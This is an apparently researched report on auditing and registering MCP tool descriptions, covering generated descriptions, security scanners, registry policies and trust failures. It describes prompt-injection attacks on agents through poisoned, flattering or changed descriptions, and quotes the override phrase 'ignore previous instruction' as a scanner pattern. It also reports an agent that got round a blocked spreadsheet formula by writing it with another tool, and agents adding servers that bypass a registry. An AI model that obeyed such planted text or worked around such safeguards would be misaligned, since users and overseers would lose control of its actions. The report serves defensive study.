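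The publisher's description also omitted a safeguard in the code of `apply_formula`, which blocks two spreadsheet functions, `INDIRECT` and `HYPERLINK`, as unsafe. With that description, an agent tried a blocked formula, received an error, and then used a more general tool to write the same formula into the sheet. With the new description, the agent declined the task before calling any tool.

However, testing covers only the claims in the draft. If the draft fails to mention that a tool keeps a copy of every file, no task will test for the copy. TRUSTDESC also drops any statement that it cannot test by running the tool. Its logs contain the calls and their results, so it might drop a true warning that the tool sends data to an advertiser. A registry should keep such a warning if the auditor can point to the code behind it.

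### How good are the generated descriptions?

Ye and colleagues evaluated TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 servers. They used a language model to write 208 tasks, four for each tool, with two based on the publisher's description and two on the generated one. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash then attempted every task with each set of descriptions.

With the publishers' descriptions, the agent completed 175 of 208 tasks (84.1%). With TRUSTDESC's descriptions, it completed an average of 182.5 (87.7%) across the four models used to write them. Descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to the most completed tasks, 187, and those by GPT-5.2 to the fewest, 179. The 4.3% improvement that Ye and colleagues report is relative, and amounts to seven or eight more tasks.

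A gain this small could partly reflect the choice of tasks, half of which came from the generated descriptions. More importantly, the agent did not get worse. At most two tasks succeeded only with the publisher's text, so a registry can probably discard that text without making tools harder to use, at a cost of cents per tool.

Completing tasks is only an indirect sign that a description is true, though, because the PDF converter that secretly uploads files would also complete its tasks.

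A second experiment tested whether the descriptions help a model choose the better of two tools. Ye and colleagues took one tool from each server and made three inferior copies of it. They then offered the agent the original and one copy, both with descriptions from TRUSTDESC. An agent choosing at random would pick the copy half the time.

| Change to the copy | How often the agent chose it |
|---|---|
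| Security checks removed | 41.6% |
| One feature disabled | 18.8% |
| Two features disabled | 14.5% |

The agent usually noticed a missing feature but was much less sensitive to missing security checks, probably because the descriptions emphasise features. A model that summarises code tends to list what a tool can do. An auditor who wants agents to prefer safer tools should require every description to state the tool's safeguards.

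TRUSTDESC also removed the hostile text from all seven publicly known poisoned tools that Ye and colleagues collected. This is a useful check that the system works as intended, but not a hard test, because TRUSTDESC never copies the publisher's description.

### Can a publisher still influence the text?

Once the comments are removed, a publisher can advertise only through the names in the code. Ye and colleagues simulated such a publisher with Gemini 3 Flash. The model copied each of 12 tools and gave the copy's functions and variables flattering names. TRUSTDESC described both versions, and an agent chose between them. Over 15 rounds, the attacking model received the result and tried new names, moving from words like "perfect" to subtler ones like "efficient".

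Ye and colleagues report that the attack's success rate varied between 44.7% and 67.4%, where "success" means only that the agent chose the renamed copy. The two tools did the same thing, so the agent would choose the copy about 50% of the time if the names had no effect. At 44.7%, the agent slightly preferred the original.

They conclude that TRUSTDESC is resilient because the rate did not rise over the 15 rounds. Their statistical tests found no trend (p = 0.87 for a straight line). But an attacker doesn't need a rising trend, because a publisher who tries 15 sets of names can keep the best one. If a set's true win rate were 67.4%, the copy would get about twice as many calls as the original.

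The best round could also have been luck. If each round used the four tasks per tool from the earlier experiment, it had about 48 choices, few enough that chance alone would produce at least one round as high as 67.4% in more than one experiment out of ten. Retesting the names from that round many times would show whether it was luck, but Ye and colleagues do not report doing this. Without that test, the data show that this attacker did not improve over time, but they do not show that flattering names are harmless.

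The experiment also let the attacker change only names. A real publisher can also change the code, such as by adding features that look impressive but do little. The agent preferred tools with more features, which suggests that this might work better than flattering names.

### Why a scanner's verdict is not an approval

Many companies and researchers offer scanners that grade MCP servers automatically, and a registry might approve whatever they pass. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in July on 64,611 different servers, the largest collection so far, and got more than 37,288 of them running well enough to study in operation.

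Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often gave conflicting results. A registry that rejected every server with an alert would exclude almost all of them. Ignoring the alerts would be no better, because many are correct.

Studies of similar software had similar results. *After the Party* (2026), a September study of add-on skills for the agent software OpenClaw, compared three scanners and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three had covered. The best scanner found about 61% of the cases in a reference set that the researchers had built. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analyzed more than 19,000 server repositories for the security company Trend Micro and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities flagged by AI were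 exploitable.

A clean result can mislead too. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, describes his scanner, which covers 74,101 servers and puts 63% of them in its lowest risk band. He points out that a scanner may report no problems because it checked the code and found none, or because it never read the code, and that most dashboards show both results in green. His scanner marks 1,944 servers "insufficient evidence" for this reason. A registry should do the same and never count a missing check as a pass.

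Scanners do better on narrow questions whose answers someone can verify. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for servers that do not fix the versions of the components they use, and 39 of 42 such findings were correct. SCAN-MCP, the system in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), traces how data moves through a server's code and has a language model suggest risks, which ordinary software then checks against the code's structure. Researchers confirmed 124 of 150 SCAN-MCP reports by running the servers in an isolated environment.

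For a registry, this means using scanners to decide what to examine first and leaving approval to a separate step. This can still create a lot of work. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, one version of their filter referred 68.5% of the texts it processed to a person.

### Adding the warnings that publishers leave out

A description may be true and still omit what a model needs to use the tool safely. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that only 7.00% of 1,856 tool descriptions and 1.83% of the notes on parameters gave any security guidance.

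One of its examples is a tool with the description "Convert a webpage to markdown". The description is accurate, but an early version of the tool would fetch any address, including private pages on the network where the server ran. An attacker could ask an agent to convert one of those pages and then read the result.

The same paper introduces SPELLSMITH, which adds the missing warnings. A language model reads a tool's name, description and inputs, then estimates which sensitive operations the tool can perform and which inputs an attacker might misuse. SPELLSMITH adds this information to the description, along with rules about which requests to refuse. It can also have the model reconsider each call before making it. It does not need the code, so an auditor could use it for closed servers.

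The researchers tested SPELLSMITH with GPT-4o and 792 malicious prompts, based on real vulnerabilities in 45 servers. These figures are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Text added to the description | Without reconsidering the call | After reconsidering the call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
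| SPELLSMITH's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

An auditor can apparently make a tool much safer by adding a few sentences of warning to its description. But a warning about the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well as a warning about the right one, and better than a general warning. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from making the model suspicious rather than from informing it accurately about the tool.

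This is a problem for a registry that promises accurate descriptions. The test prompts were all malicious, so the results do not show how many legitimate requests a suspicious model would refuse. If every description contained a warning, models might also start to ignore the warnings. An auditor should state what the tool can do, such as "Fetches any address, including private ones", and add a rule only with evidence of a risk.

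SPELLSMITH also complicates the first audit question, because its warnings are instructions to the model, and a ban on all instructions would rule them out. A better test is whether an instruction protects the user by limiting the tool's use, or increases the tool's use, its access to data or its influence over other tools.

### What an auditor cannot learn from the code

Reading the code works only if the auditor has it. Ye and colleagues exclude closed and remote servers from their method, as do Song and colleagues. When Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random from a popular list, they had to drop eight that were remote or required a paid account. For servers like these, the auditor can rely only on what the publisher says and how the server behaves when called.

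Even open code may change the day after the audit. Schipper counted an average of 3,657 releases a day across the servers he tracks. An auditor can detect a new release of a local server by comparing package hashes, but this doesn't reveal changes to components that the package downloads without specifying an exact version. The auditor can check for such components in advance and reject any package that has them.

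Deliberately malicious code is the hardest case. Ye and colleagues assume that a tool's code contains no openly malicious behaviour, and argue that antivirus software and code scanners can find such behaviour before installation. *When MCP Servers Attack* gives reason to doubt this. It tested two open-source scanners on 120 generated malicious servers of 12 kinds. Both had limited success, and one, mcp-scan, detected only four servers, all with poisoned descriptions.

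A malicious publisher can also write code to deceive the auditor. Song and colleagues warn that misleading comments or deliberately confusing code could cause the model that summarises the code to describe it wrongly. TRUSTDESC removes the comments, but it does not look inside outside libraries, so it would miss a harmful operation hidden in one. Its trial runs would not help much if the code were written to stay harmless until a date after the audit.

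Some risks arise only when tools are used together. Of SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports, 8,422 involved several tools used in sequence. The researchers confirmed 19 of these reports and could not reproduce the effect in any of them by calling only the last tool in the chain. An auditor could therefore describe each tool accurately without telling the model what the tools do together.

### Testing a server from the outside

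An auditor who can't see the code can still call the tool and compare the results with its description. This is black-box testing, and it works on remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active MCP servers on the open internet in July and tested 414 by interacting with them, so the method is practical on a fairly large scale.

An auditor can test a tool against its own description. *ToFu* (2026) describes a system that derives checks from each tool's published definition and calls the tool with unusual inputs to see whether it fails them. For example, a tool that should read files in one folder should refuse a path outside it. Across 3,405 tools, the system found 253 verified bugs in 118 open-source servers.

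Software can also write a description from trial calls alone. Samaya AI, a company that develops AI agents, reports that its ToolObserver beat earlier methods by 18.6% on average on a benchmark of poorly documented tools. The improvement was largest when the agent started with little more than meaningless tool names. A registry could use this method to draft descriptions of closed servers without relying on the publisher's text.

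Testing a tool from the outside is a good way to prove its description wrong. One failed call is enough to refute the claim that `apply_formula` adds a missing equals sign. It is much harder to prove a description right this way, because the server may behave differently for other inputs, users or dates. Outside tests also reveal little about what the server does with the data, such as whether `get_forecast` keeps a record of every city requested.

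An auditor can sometimes detect that a tool leaks data by giving it an email address that exists nowhere else and watching for messages to that address. A message would show that the address had leaked, but receiving none would not rule out a leak, since the publisher might store the address or use it later.

### What a person can add

Human reviewers are best used to judge cases that software has already flagged. AppSec Santa's reviewer saw that most of the 27 hits were normal advice, and Shi and colleagues' reviewers found eight false alarms among the 200 mismatches they checked. A person can also judge whether an omission matters to users. Software can detect that a tool stores a temporary file, but a person has to decide whether a two-sentence description should mention it.

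Human reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. Shi and colleagues had two people label each of their 400 tools and a third settle any disagreements. A registry could use this procedure only for tools that send data, spend money or delete things, and accept a single reviewer for a low-risk tool, such as one that returns the current time.

The reviewer can also ask the publisher of a closed server what it stores and for how long, which testing can't show. The answer may be false, but the registry can record who gave it. Schipper labels every finding in his index as attested (supported by a verifiable record), reported by a third party, or inferred by a scanner. A description registry could label its claims in a similar way. The record for a remote weather tool might then show that the auditor tested the forecast but has only the publisher's word that the server keeps no history of searches.

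## Which registries in use today control descriptions?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the maintainers of the official MCP Registry all run registries open to outside publishers, and none of them writes the tool descriptions. OpenAI and Microsoft require publishers to keep their descriptions fixed, though in different ways. Only companies that run catalogues for their own agents ever replace publishers' descriptions, and many of them keep the originals.

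| System | Who writes the tool descriptions | Who reviews them | Which copy the model reads | What happens when the server changes | Who can remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plugin directory | Publisher | OpenAI's review team at first, then automated checks | OpenAI's stored copy | The old text stays until the new text passes | OpenAI or the publisher |
| Windows on-device agent registry (preview) | Publisher | Microsoft's guides describe no review of the text | The package's list, which must match the server's | A mismatch takes the server out of default mode | Microsoft announced a way to revoke servers in 2025 |
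| Official MCP Registry (preview) | Publisher, outside the registry | Nobody at the registry | The server's live text | The registry does not track tool definitions | The registry's maintainers |
| Anthropic's connector directory | Publisher | An automatic scan, plus human testers for some connectors | The server's live text | Claude reads the new text at the next connection | Anthropic, also at the publisher's request |
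| Company-run catalogue | Publisher, unless the company rewrites the text | The company | Whatever the company's gateway passes on | The company approves each new version | The company |

### OpenAI's plugin directory

A plugin adds abilities to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can connect them to an MCP server on the internet. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a publisher to verify its identity and prove that it controls the server's domain by placing a token there. The publisher must also supply a demo account, a video, five tasks that the plugin should complete and three requests that it should not carry out.

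During submission, OpenAI scans the server and stores a record that includes each tool's name, title, description, schemas and annotations, along with the server-wide instructions, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. This record covers nearly all the server-written text that could reach a model before the first tool call. ChatGPT has used server-wide instructions only since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*.

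Once the plugin is public, the model reads the stored definitions, while tool calls go to the publisher's live server. OpenAI also ties the definitions to one server, and a publisher must submit a new plugin to change the host name. The publisher therefore cannot get approval with one server and then switch users to another. It can still change the software at the same address, because OpenAI stores a copy of the definitions but not of the code.

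The test tasks give reviewers some evidence that the tools work as described, but the publisher chooses the tasks.

#### Deleted, new and changed tools

After publication, OpenAI scans each server daily and compares its tools with the stored definitions. It calls this continuous review, and the result depends on the kind of change:

- **Deleted tools:** OpenAI removes the tool from the published list as soon as a scan detects the deletion.
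- **New tools:** Users get the tool only after its definition has passed automated checks.
- **Changed tools:** The old definition stays in use until the new one passes.

In OpenAI's example, a publisher adds a `create_note` tool, adds a `folder` parameter to its `search` tool, and deletes `archive_note`. The next scan removes `archive_note` at once. If `create_note` passes but OpenAI holds back the change to `search`, users get `create_note` and the old version of `search`. A check that has found no problem so far does not count as a pass until it finishes.

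This makes a rug pull in a description harder, because the new text reaches no user until it has passed a check. However, an update gets less scrutiny than a first submission. Software checks the update, and OpenAI's review team normally sees a held update only if the publisher appeals. OpenAI's guides for publishers give no accuracy figures for the checks. An automated check of the text alone may be a weak barrier, since such detectors did badly in Song and colleagues' experiment.

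When OpenAI holds back a change, it shows the publisher the issues it found, and the publisher can revise the description and request another scan immediately. Honest publishers need this feedback, but an attacker could also use it to tune a malicious description automatically, much as *MCP-ITP* does. OpenAI could make this harder by sending a tool to a human reviewer after several failed scans.

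A stored description can also become false. Suppose the publisher changes the server so that `archive_note` deletes notes permanently. The change takes effect at once. Even if the publisher also updates the description, the model keeps reading the old one until the next scan, or longer if OpenAI holds back the update. If the publisher doesn't update the description, comparing definitions will never reveal the change.

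#### The earlier rule

Until some time in autumn 2026, a publisher could not change a description without a new review. In the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a developer quoted OpenAI as saying that the names, signatures and descriptions of published tools were "locked for safety". Another publisher, jbrodriguez, reported in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* that a small change to one description did not appear in ChatGPT, even after the plugin was reinstalled. Someone signing as "Mark G." explained in a reply that ChatGPT was using the reviewed snapshot. Under OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, the publisher had to scan the server again, submit a new version for review and publish it after approval.

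OpenAI's *Plugins*, an export of the full documentation, still contained the rule on 31 August 2026. By 5 November, the documentation described continuous review instead. OpenAI had already relaxed a related rule by May, announcing in *Widget updates no longer require an update submission* that publishers could change widgets (the interactive displays a plugin can show in a chat) without a new submission.

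The earlier rule gave stronger protection because a new description went through the same kind of review as the first one. It also made publishers wait for that review even when a change made the description more accurate.

Microsoft is making a similar change in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Until now, people who built agents for Copilot copied a server's tool definitions into the agent's package and had to republish the package whenever a description changed. With dynamic tool discovery, Copilot fetches the definitions from the server during use, and automatic classifiers screen each new or changed tool before users get it. Microsoft is introducing this first for its own agents. A server can also return a different list of tools to each user, which makes audits harder because an auditor's account may receive different text from a customer's.

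#### Rules against promotion

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit any text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins, such as an instruction to prefer one plugin over the rest. The ban covers titles, annotations and every other field that a model can read, so it applies to shadowing as well as to promotional language. Publishers may not use tool names like `pick_me`, `best` or `official`. The guidelines also bar descriptions from recommending a tool for more situations than its purpose and the user's intent justify. Exa's advice to use its tool for any task involving code could well break this rule.

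The guidelines also bar plugins from using a search function and a generic "run this" function to reach operations that reviewers have not seen individually. Cartograph, the proxy that gives an agent only three tools, would therefore probably not qualify as a plugin, although its makers built it partly to protect the model.

OpenAI requires descriptions to mention relevant limitations and side effects, and it may reject a plugin whose descriptions are incomplete. This requirement is harder to enforce than the ban on promotion, because a reviewer can't notice an omission without knowing what the tool does. When OpenAI finds a fault, it returns the text to the publisher to correct, so the publisher still writes the description.

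### The Windows on-device agent registry

Agents on Windows 11 can use a registry to find MCP servers installed on the same computer. Microsoft announced its plans for the registry in Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), published that May. It listed five security requirements for servers and warned that they might change. Two of its guides from May and June 2026 cover some of them:

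| Announced in May 2025 | In the 2026 guides |
|---|---|
| A server cannot change its tool definitions while running | The package lists the tools, and the server's replies must match the list exactly |
| Every package has a Windows identity | A server needs one to run in a contained session |
| A server declares the privileges it needs | A server declares which of the user's folders it wants to access |
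| Publishers sign their code | The guides do not list signing as a separate requirement |
| Servers undergo security testing | The guides do not mention such testing |

The first requirement matters most for descriptions. According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, the package must contain all the server's tools with their descriptions and schemas, and the server may not change any of this while running. If the server's replies differ from the package, it no longer runs in what Microsoft calls default mode. Hosts can also read the list of tools without starting the server.

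The rule's practical reach is still limited. The guide that explains it covers MCP bundles, but agents cannot reach servers packaged in this format through the registry by default. To test such a server, a developer must turn on a setting that reduces Windows' protections. The supported route is MSIX, a standard Windows package format, and MSIX packages must include the same declarations. In June 2026, Microsoft described the system as a public preview and warned that it might change substantially before release.

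Microsoft's matching rule prevents a server from declaring one description at installation and sending another when an agent connects. It does not prevent a publisher from putting the same hostile text in both the package and the server, or from releasing a new version that changes the text in both places. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that its requirements would prevent attacks such as tool poisoning, but it used that term for unvetted or low-quality servers that expose dangerous functions.

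Windows also runs contained servers in a separate session under their own user account, without direct access to the user's files. This limits what a hostile server's code can do, but the host still receives the server's description, which can influence the use of other tools. File permissions also apply to the whole host, so once a user grants access for one server, every server the host uses gets the same access.

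### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry does not supply approved tool descriptions. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a record contains the server's unique name, where to find it, how to start it, and other information to help people discover it, such as a general description of the server. For example, a record can link version 1.2.0 of a weather server to a package called `weather-mcp` on npm, a public store of JavaScript software. The host still gets the tool definitions from the server.

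The registry does verify names. A name such as `io.github.user/server-name` belongs to a GitHub account, and one such as `com.example/server` belongs to a web domain. Publishers must prove that they control the account or domain before they can use the name. This stops an attacker from publishing under a well-known company's domain, but the attacker can still register a similar domain and get a verified name for it.

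The maintainers leave security scanning to package stores such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, which look for malicious or vulnerable code, and to downstream catalogues, which can add their own checks and ratings. This doesn't ensure that anyone compares a tool's description with its behaviour. If a remote server has no public package, only a downstream catalogue would examine it. The maintainers themselves limit the length of free-text fields and can remove spam or malicious servers by hand.

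Hosts are meant to read the Model Context Protocol registry through marketplaces rather than directly. Marketplaces are expected to copy new records about once an hour, add their own information, and offer the result to hosts through a common interface. Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft back the registry, which is still in preview.

A description registry could be one of these downstream catalogues. It could list each server under its verified name and add the approved text. Hosts would need additional software to use that text, because the common interface tells them where to find servers but does not replace what the servers send.

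### Anthropic's connector directory

Claude users connect to remote MCP servers through connectors. Anthropic labels the connectors in its directory "Verified" or "Community". It uses "Custom" for servers that users add themselves, and it has not reviewed these.

An automatic scan checks each submission against Anthropic's policies, and connectors start with the Community label. Anthropic may then select connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users for a closer review, in which people test every tool. Publishers cannot apply for this review. Focusing on useful connectors is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but an obscure connector may never get more than a scan. Anthropic also warns that even the Verified label is neither a security audit nor a guarantee.

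Anthropic's rules for descriptions resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic rejects text that tells Claude to call tools the user did not ask for, interferes with other tools, contains hidden instructions or promotes products. Under its directory policy, a description must precisely match what the tool does and may not promise features the tool lacks.

The main difference comes after approval, when publishers can change a connector's tools by updating their own server, and Anthropic does not ask them to resubmit it. A July 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* states that there is no scheduled re-review and that Claude picks up the new tools on the next connection. The directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews" but gives no timetable. A publisher could therefore pass the scan with a harmless description and replace it the next day.

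The text on the directory page is controlled more tightly than the descriptions that Claude reads. A reviewer has to approve changes to the tool names displayed on the page, but publishers can rewrite the descriptions without approval. They can presumably change the annotations too, which matters because Claude may run a tool marked as read-only without asking the user to confirm each call.

Anthropic handles plugins more strictly. These are packages of files that can include a local MCP server. When a publisher updates a plugin, Anthropic repeats the validation and security scan, and the directory keeps offering the last published version until a newer one is published, so the files users receive cannot change without a check. But if the plugin connects to a remote server, that server still supplies its own tool descriptions live.

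Anthropic's reviewers can edit a plugin's name and short description, and the directory then keeps the reviewer's wording. This is the closest any public directory comes to replacing descriptions, but it applies to the listing, not the tool descriptions. For connectors, Anthropic cannot edit even the description on the directory page.

Anthropic may remove any listing at any time under its terms. Removal makes a connector harder to find, but someone who knows the server's address can still add it as a custom connector.

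### Company-run catalogues

A company can control its agents' tools more tightly than a public directory can, because it decides which servers the agents can reach. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a pattern for a catalogue of approved tools in *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*. Each entry records a tool's approved version, the permissions it needs, the sensitivity of its data, the date of its security review and the date its approval expires.

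AWS recommends enforcing the catalogue in two places:

- Agents reach tools only through a gateway, which applies rules that refuse every tool the company has not explicitly permitted. The gateway is not enough by itself, because any agent that can reach it can use a newly added tool unless a rule prevents this.
- Programmers' tools fetch a list of approved servers when they start and typically refresh it every 24 hours. If the company takes a locally installed server off the list, the programmer's software shuts it down.

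The expiry date is a useful addition, because it prompts a new review even if only a remote server's code has changed.

AWS pays less attention to who writes the descriptions. *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management* advises companies to refuse any tool whose documentation lacks a statement of purpose, parameter schemas, error codes, rate limits or authentication requirements. AWS's security guidance recommends that companies "enrich" a tool's metadata with descriptions and usage examples when they add it. Neither document tells companies to delete the publisher's text, so a hostile sentence could remain beside the company's additions. Both documents are recommendations, and neither includes data on how many companies follow them.

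ChatGPT gives companies simpler control. According to a reply in the forum thread *MCP App updates / notification*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools, and a company's administrators must refresh and republish the app to accept changes. ChatGPT does not notify them when an app needs another review. The snapshot protects the company from sudden changes to text that the publisher still writes.

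Boomi's gateway lets a company's administrator rewrite the main description of a tool from a connected server and the descriptions of its parameters. The administrator can also fix a parameter's value, for example so that a tool for creating GitHub repositories always makes them private. When a value is fixed, the gateway enforces the limit stated in the new description, which the override in Stacklok's database example does not do.

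Boomi adds the customised tool to the server's list alongside the original, so the administrator also has to use access controls to limit agents to the customised version. Otherwise the model could still read the publisher's description.

### One description in five systems

Suppose a publisher submits the advertising version of `upload_file`, which includes an instruction to use the tool whenever the user mentions a file but no warning that the download links are public.

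OpenAI would probably reject the instruction as too broad, and the publisher would have to write a cleaner description for OpenAI to store. The warning would appear only if a reviewer noticed it was missing. Anthropic should reject the advertising too, but the publisher could restore it after approval. On Windows, the original text would satisfy the matching rule if the package and the server contained the same words. The official MCP Registry could list the server without receiving the text. A company with a gateway like Boomi's could delete the advertising itself, and could add the warning if someone there knew the links were public.

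OpenAI and Windows therefore freeze the publisher's text, and only the company gateway replaces it. OpenAI already has much of what a public description registry needs, because it stores descriptions separately from the server, ties them to a host name and gives the model the stored copy. It mainly lacks an independent author for the descriptions. OpenAI could start by letting its reviewers edit them, as Anthropic's reviewers already do with plugin listings.

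## What has to be trusted, and what happens when that trust fails?

An independent registry would take control of tool descriptions away from publishers, but users would then have to trust the registry instead. Suzuki and Abe (2026), in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, describe trust as accepting a statement that computers cannot settle from the evidence alone. They argue for making each such assumption explicit, so that people know which one to revise when something goes wrong. A description registry depends on six:

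| Assumption | What an attacker gains if it fails | How many users it affects | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry is honest | Any text in the model's context, with a valid signature | All the registry's users, or a few chosen victims | Comparing the texts that different hosts receive |
| Its keys and accounts are safe | The same, until the registry replaces the key | All the registry's users | Signed records that the registry did not issue |
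| Its auditors are competent | Approval of a false or hostile description | Everyone who uses that tool | A second audit or a user's complaint |
| Names belong to their rightful owners | Another publisher's users and reputation | Everyone who still uses the old name or address | A new owner or key behind the name |
| The host uses no other source of descriptions | A direct route into the model's context | Users of that host or installation | Comparing the model's input with the registry's records |
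| The live server behaves as it did when audited | Whatever data and powers the user gives the tool | Everyone who uses that server | Repeated tests and records of what the server sends |

### Insiders and stolen keys

A host cannot distinguish a dishonest registry from an honest one whose signing key was stolen, because the hostile text has a valid signature in both cases. Anyone who controls the key could rewrite the description of one popular tool and use shadowing to influence the other tools on the same host. If every user received the new text, somebody would probably notice soon. An attack on a single company would be much harder to spot, because everyone else would still see the approved version.

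The registry that Narajala and colleagues designed for companies follows the zero-trust principle, so it checks every request and treats no agent or tool as safe by default. An administrator registers both agents and tools. Before an agent can use a tool, the registry checks the agent's identity, the company's access rules and the tool's trust score, which falls if one of the tool's components has a known vulnerability. The agent then receives a credential that works only for that tool and soon expires.

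These measures keep outsiders from listing fake tools and make a stolen credential less useful, but they do not restrain the administrator. In one of the paper's examples, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner called SecureCodeAnalyzerV2 and changes the rules so that every code-scanning agent may use it on all the company's code. The scanner then inserts backdoors. The registry's checks all succeed because the administrator wrote the rules they enforce. Requiring a second person to approve new tools would help only if rule changes also required a second person's approval.

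Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a trusted administrator and that their central services are a single point of failure. They leave tests against simulated attacks to future work.

### The Smithery flaw: one credential for 3,000 servers

Smithery is a public registry that also builds and runs MCP servers, using code and a configuration file that each publisher supplies. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that the configuration file could point to a folder outside the publisher's code. They pointed it to the home folder of the account that built the servers, and had the build process send them the folder's contents.

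The folder contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used. Smithery needed the token only for Fly.io's store of software images, but anyone who held it could also run commands on the machines. The token covered 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. The researchers recorded the traffic to one server and found a client's API key in it. Smithery replaced the token a day after GitGuardian's report and finished the repair the next day. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

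A separate description registry would have helped a little. If an attacker had used the token to rewrite the servers' tool descriptions, hosts that used approved text would have ignored the changes. But the attacker could still have collected API keys or put instructions into the tools' results.

If Smithery had also run the description registry, and the same token had given access to the registry's signing key, an attacker could have signed the new descriptions too. A company that hosts servers should therefore not sign their descriptions, or should at least keep the signing key on entirely separate systems.

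### Mistakes by auditors

An auditor's mistake usually does less damage than a stolen key, because it lets through one bad description rather than any number of them. But an attacker can keep submitting tools until one passes.

Auditors can also approve a benign tool that outsiders can take over. Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the server repositories they analyzed (3.1% to 8.6%) contain exploitable vulnerabilities. They advise against relying on a language model alone to review complex applications. Checking in several stages reduced the model's invented findings but did not eliminate them.

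### Names and addresses that change hands

Registry operators also have to know that a server still belongs to the publisher they approved. Li and Gao's "First Look" study measured how often this could go wrong across 67,057 servers listed in six public registries in June and July 2025. Smithery and npm store the servers' files. The other four registries, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, only link to them, nearly always on GitHub.

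| Weakness | What Li and Gao found | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| A registry still lists a server from a deleted GitHub account | 212 servers | Register the account name and publish a new server at the old address |
| A publisher has renamed an account, and the old link redirects to the new one | 304 servers | Register the old name, which ends the redirection |
| A publisher has pasted a GitHub access token into a public configuration example | Nine tokens, five of which still worked | Edit the publisher's real server |
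| npm packages share a name except for a prefix or suffix such as `-mcp` | 408 groups, 80.6% of them with different maintainers | Pass off a package as somebody else's |

The first two rows add up to 516 servers, about 1% of the 52,539 in the four link-only registries. Li and Gao did not try to register any of the accounts. They counted an account name as available if GitHub no longer had a user by that name, but GitHub withholds deleted names for 90 days, so an attacker would have had to wait for some of them. Even so, 1% is a lot, because an attacker would need to take over only one widely used server.

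The last row measures confusion more than attacks. Two developers can innocently publish `image-mcp` and `mcp-image`, but a user can't tell from the names which, if either, is official.

The study also gives some idea of how little vetting these registries did. Li and Gao's scanner found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code, and 37 of the 41 they checked by hand were real. It found only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions, mostly demonstrations for teaching or research. This is mildly reassuring about explicit poisoning, but the scanner looked for phrases like "ignore previous instruction" and attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed flattering or false descriptions.

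*Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports more recent figures from OX Security, which sells security products. In October, the company's researchers examined 15,465 servers from five registries. The servers used 5,095 different hostnames, of which 2.3% no longer led anywhere and six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured with the old address.

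The wrong person can also obtain a prefix that identifies a publisher. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported this problem on ClawHub, a registry of skills for the agent software OpenClaw.

If a server is taken over, a description registry stops the new owner from changing the text the model reads. But if the registry identifies a remote server only by its web address, the new owner inherits the approved description. The new owner can get a valid certificate for the domain, so the host's identity check succeeds. To prevent this, the registry should also tie each record to a key held by the publisher and withdraw the record if the domain expires.

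### Hosts that use other sources

A registry cannot protect a host that also accepts descriptions from elsewhere. Users often install servers by following instructions they find online. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking that it was unaltered.

Agents install servers too. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reported that coding agents were installing deprecated servers that appeared in their training data. Nobody is fixing the serious flaws in those servers. If an agent can add a server to the host's settings, and the host then loads that server's own descriptions, the agent has bypassed the registry even without an attacker. The host should therefore enforce the registry rule in software that the agent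 cannot edit.

A gradual rollout creates a similar gap. Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP in which an authority certifies servers and each message carries proof of who sent it. During the transition, hosts would accept uncertified servers but show a warning. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to stay in this mode if most servers remain uncertified, which would cancel the benefit.

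The host can also come under attack. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that an attacker had published a malicious extension in the Cursor editor's marketplace. The extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a tunnel so the attacker could connect to it. A description registry would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on a tool description. Malicious code with enough access to the host could also replace an approved description after the host had verified it.

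### A true description and a changed server

The hardest case for a description registry is a server that changes its behaviour without changing its definition. The best-known example is `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as expected. The only change in version 1.0.16 was a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address controlled by the package's developer.

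An auditor could truthfully have described the earlier versions as sending an email through Postmark to the given recipients. That description was still true of the new version, but it left out the extra recipient.

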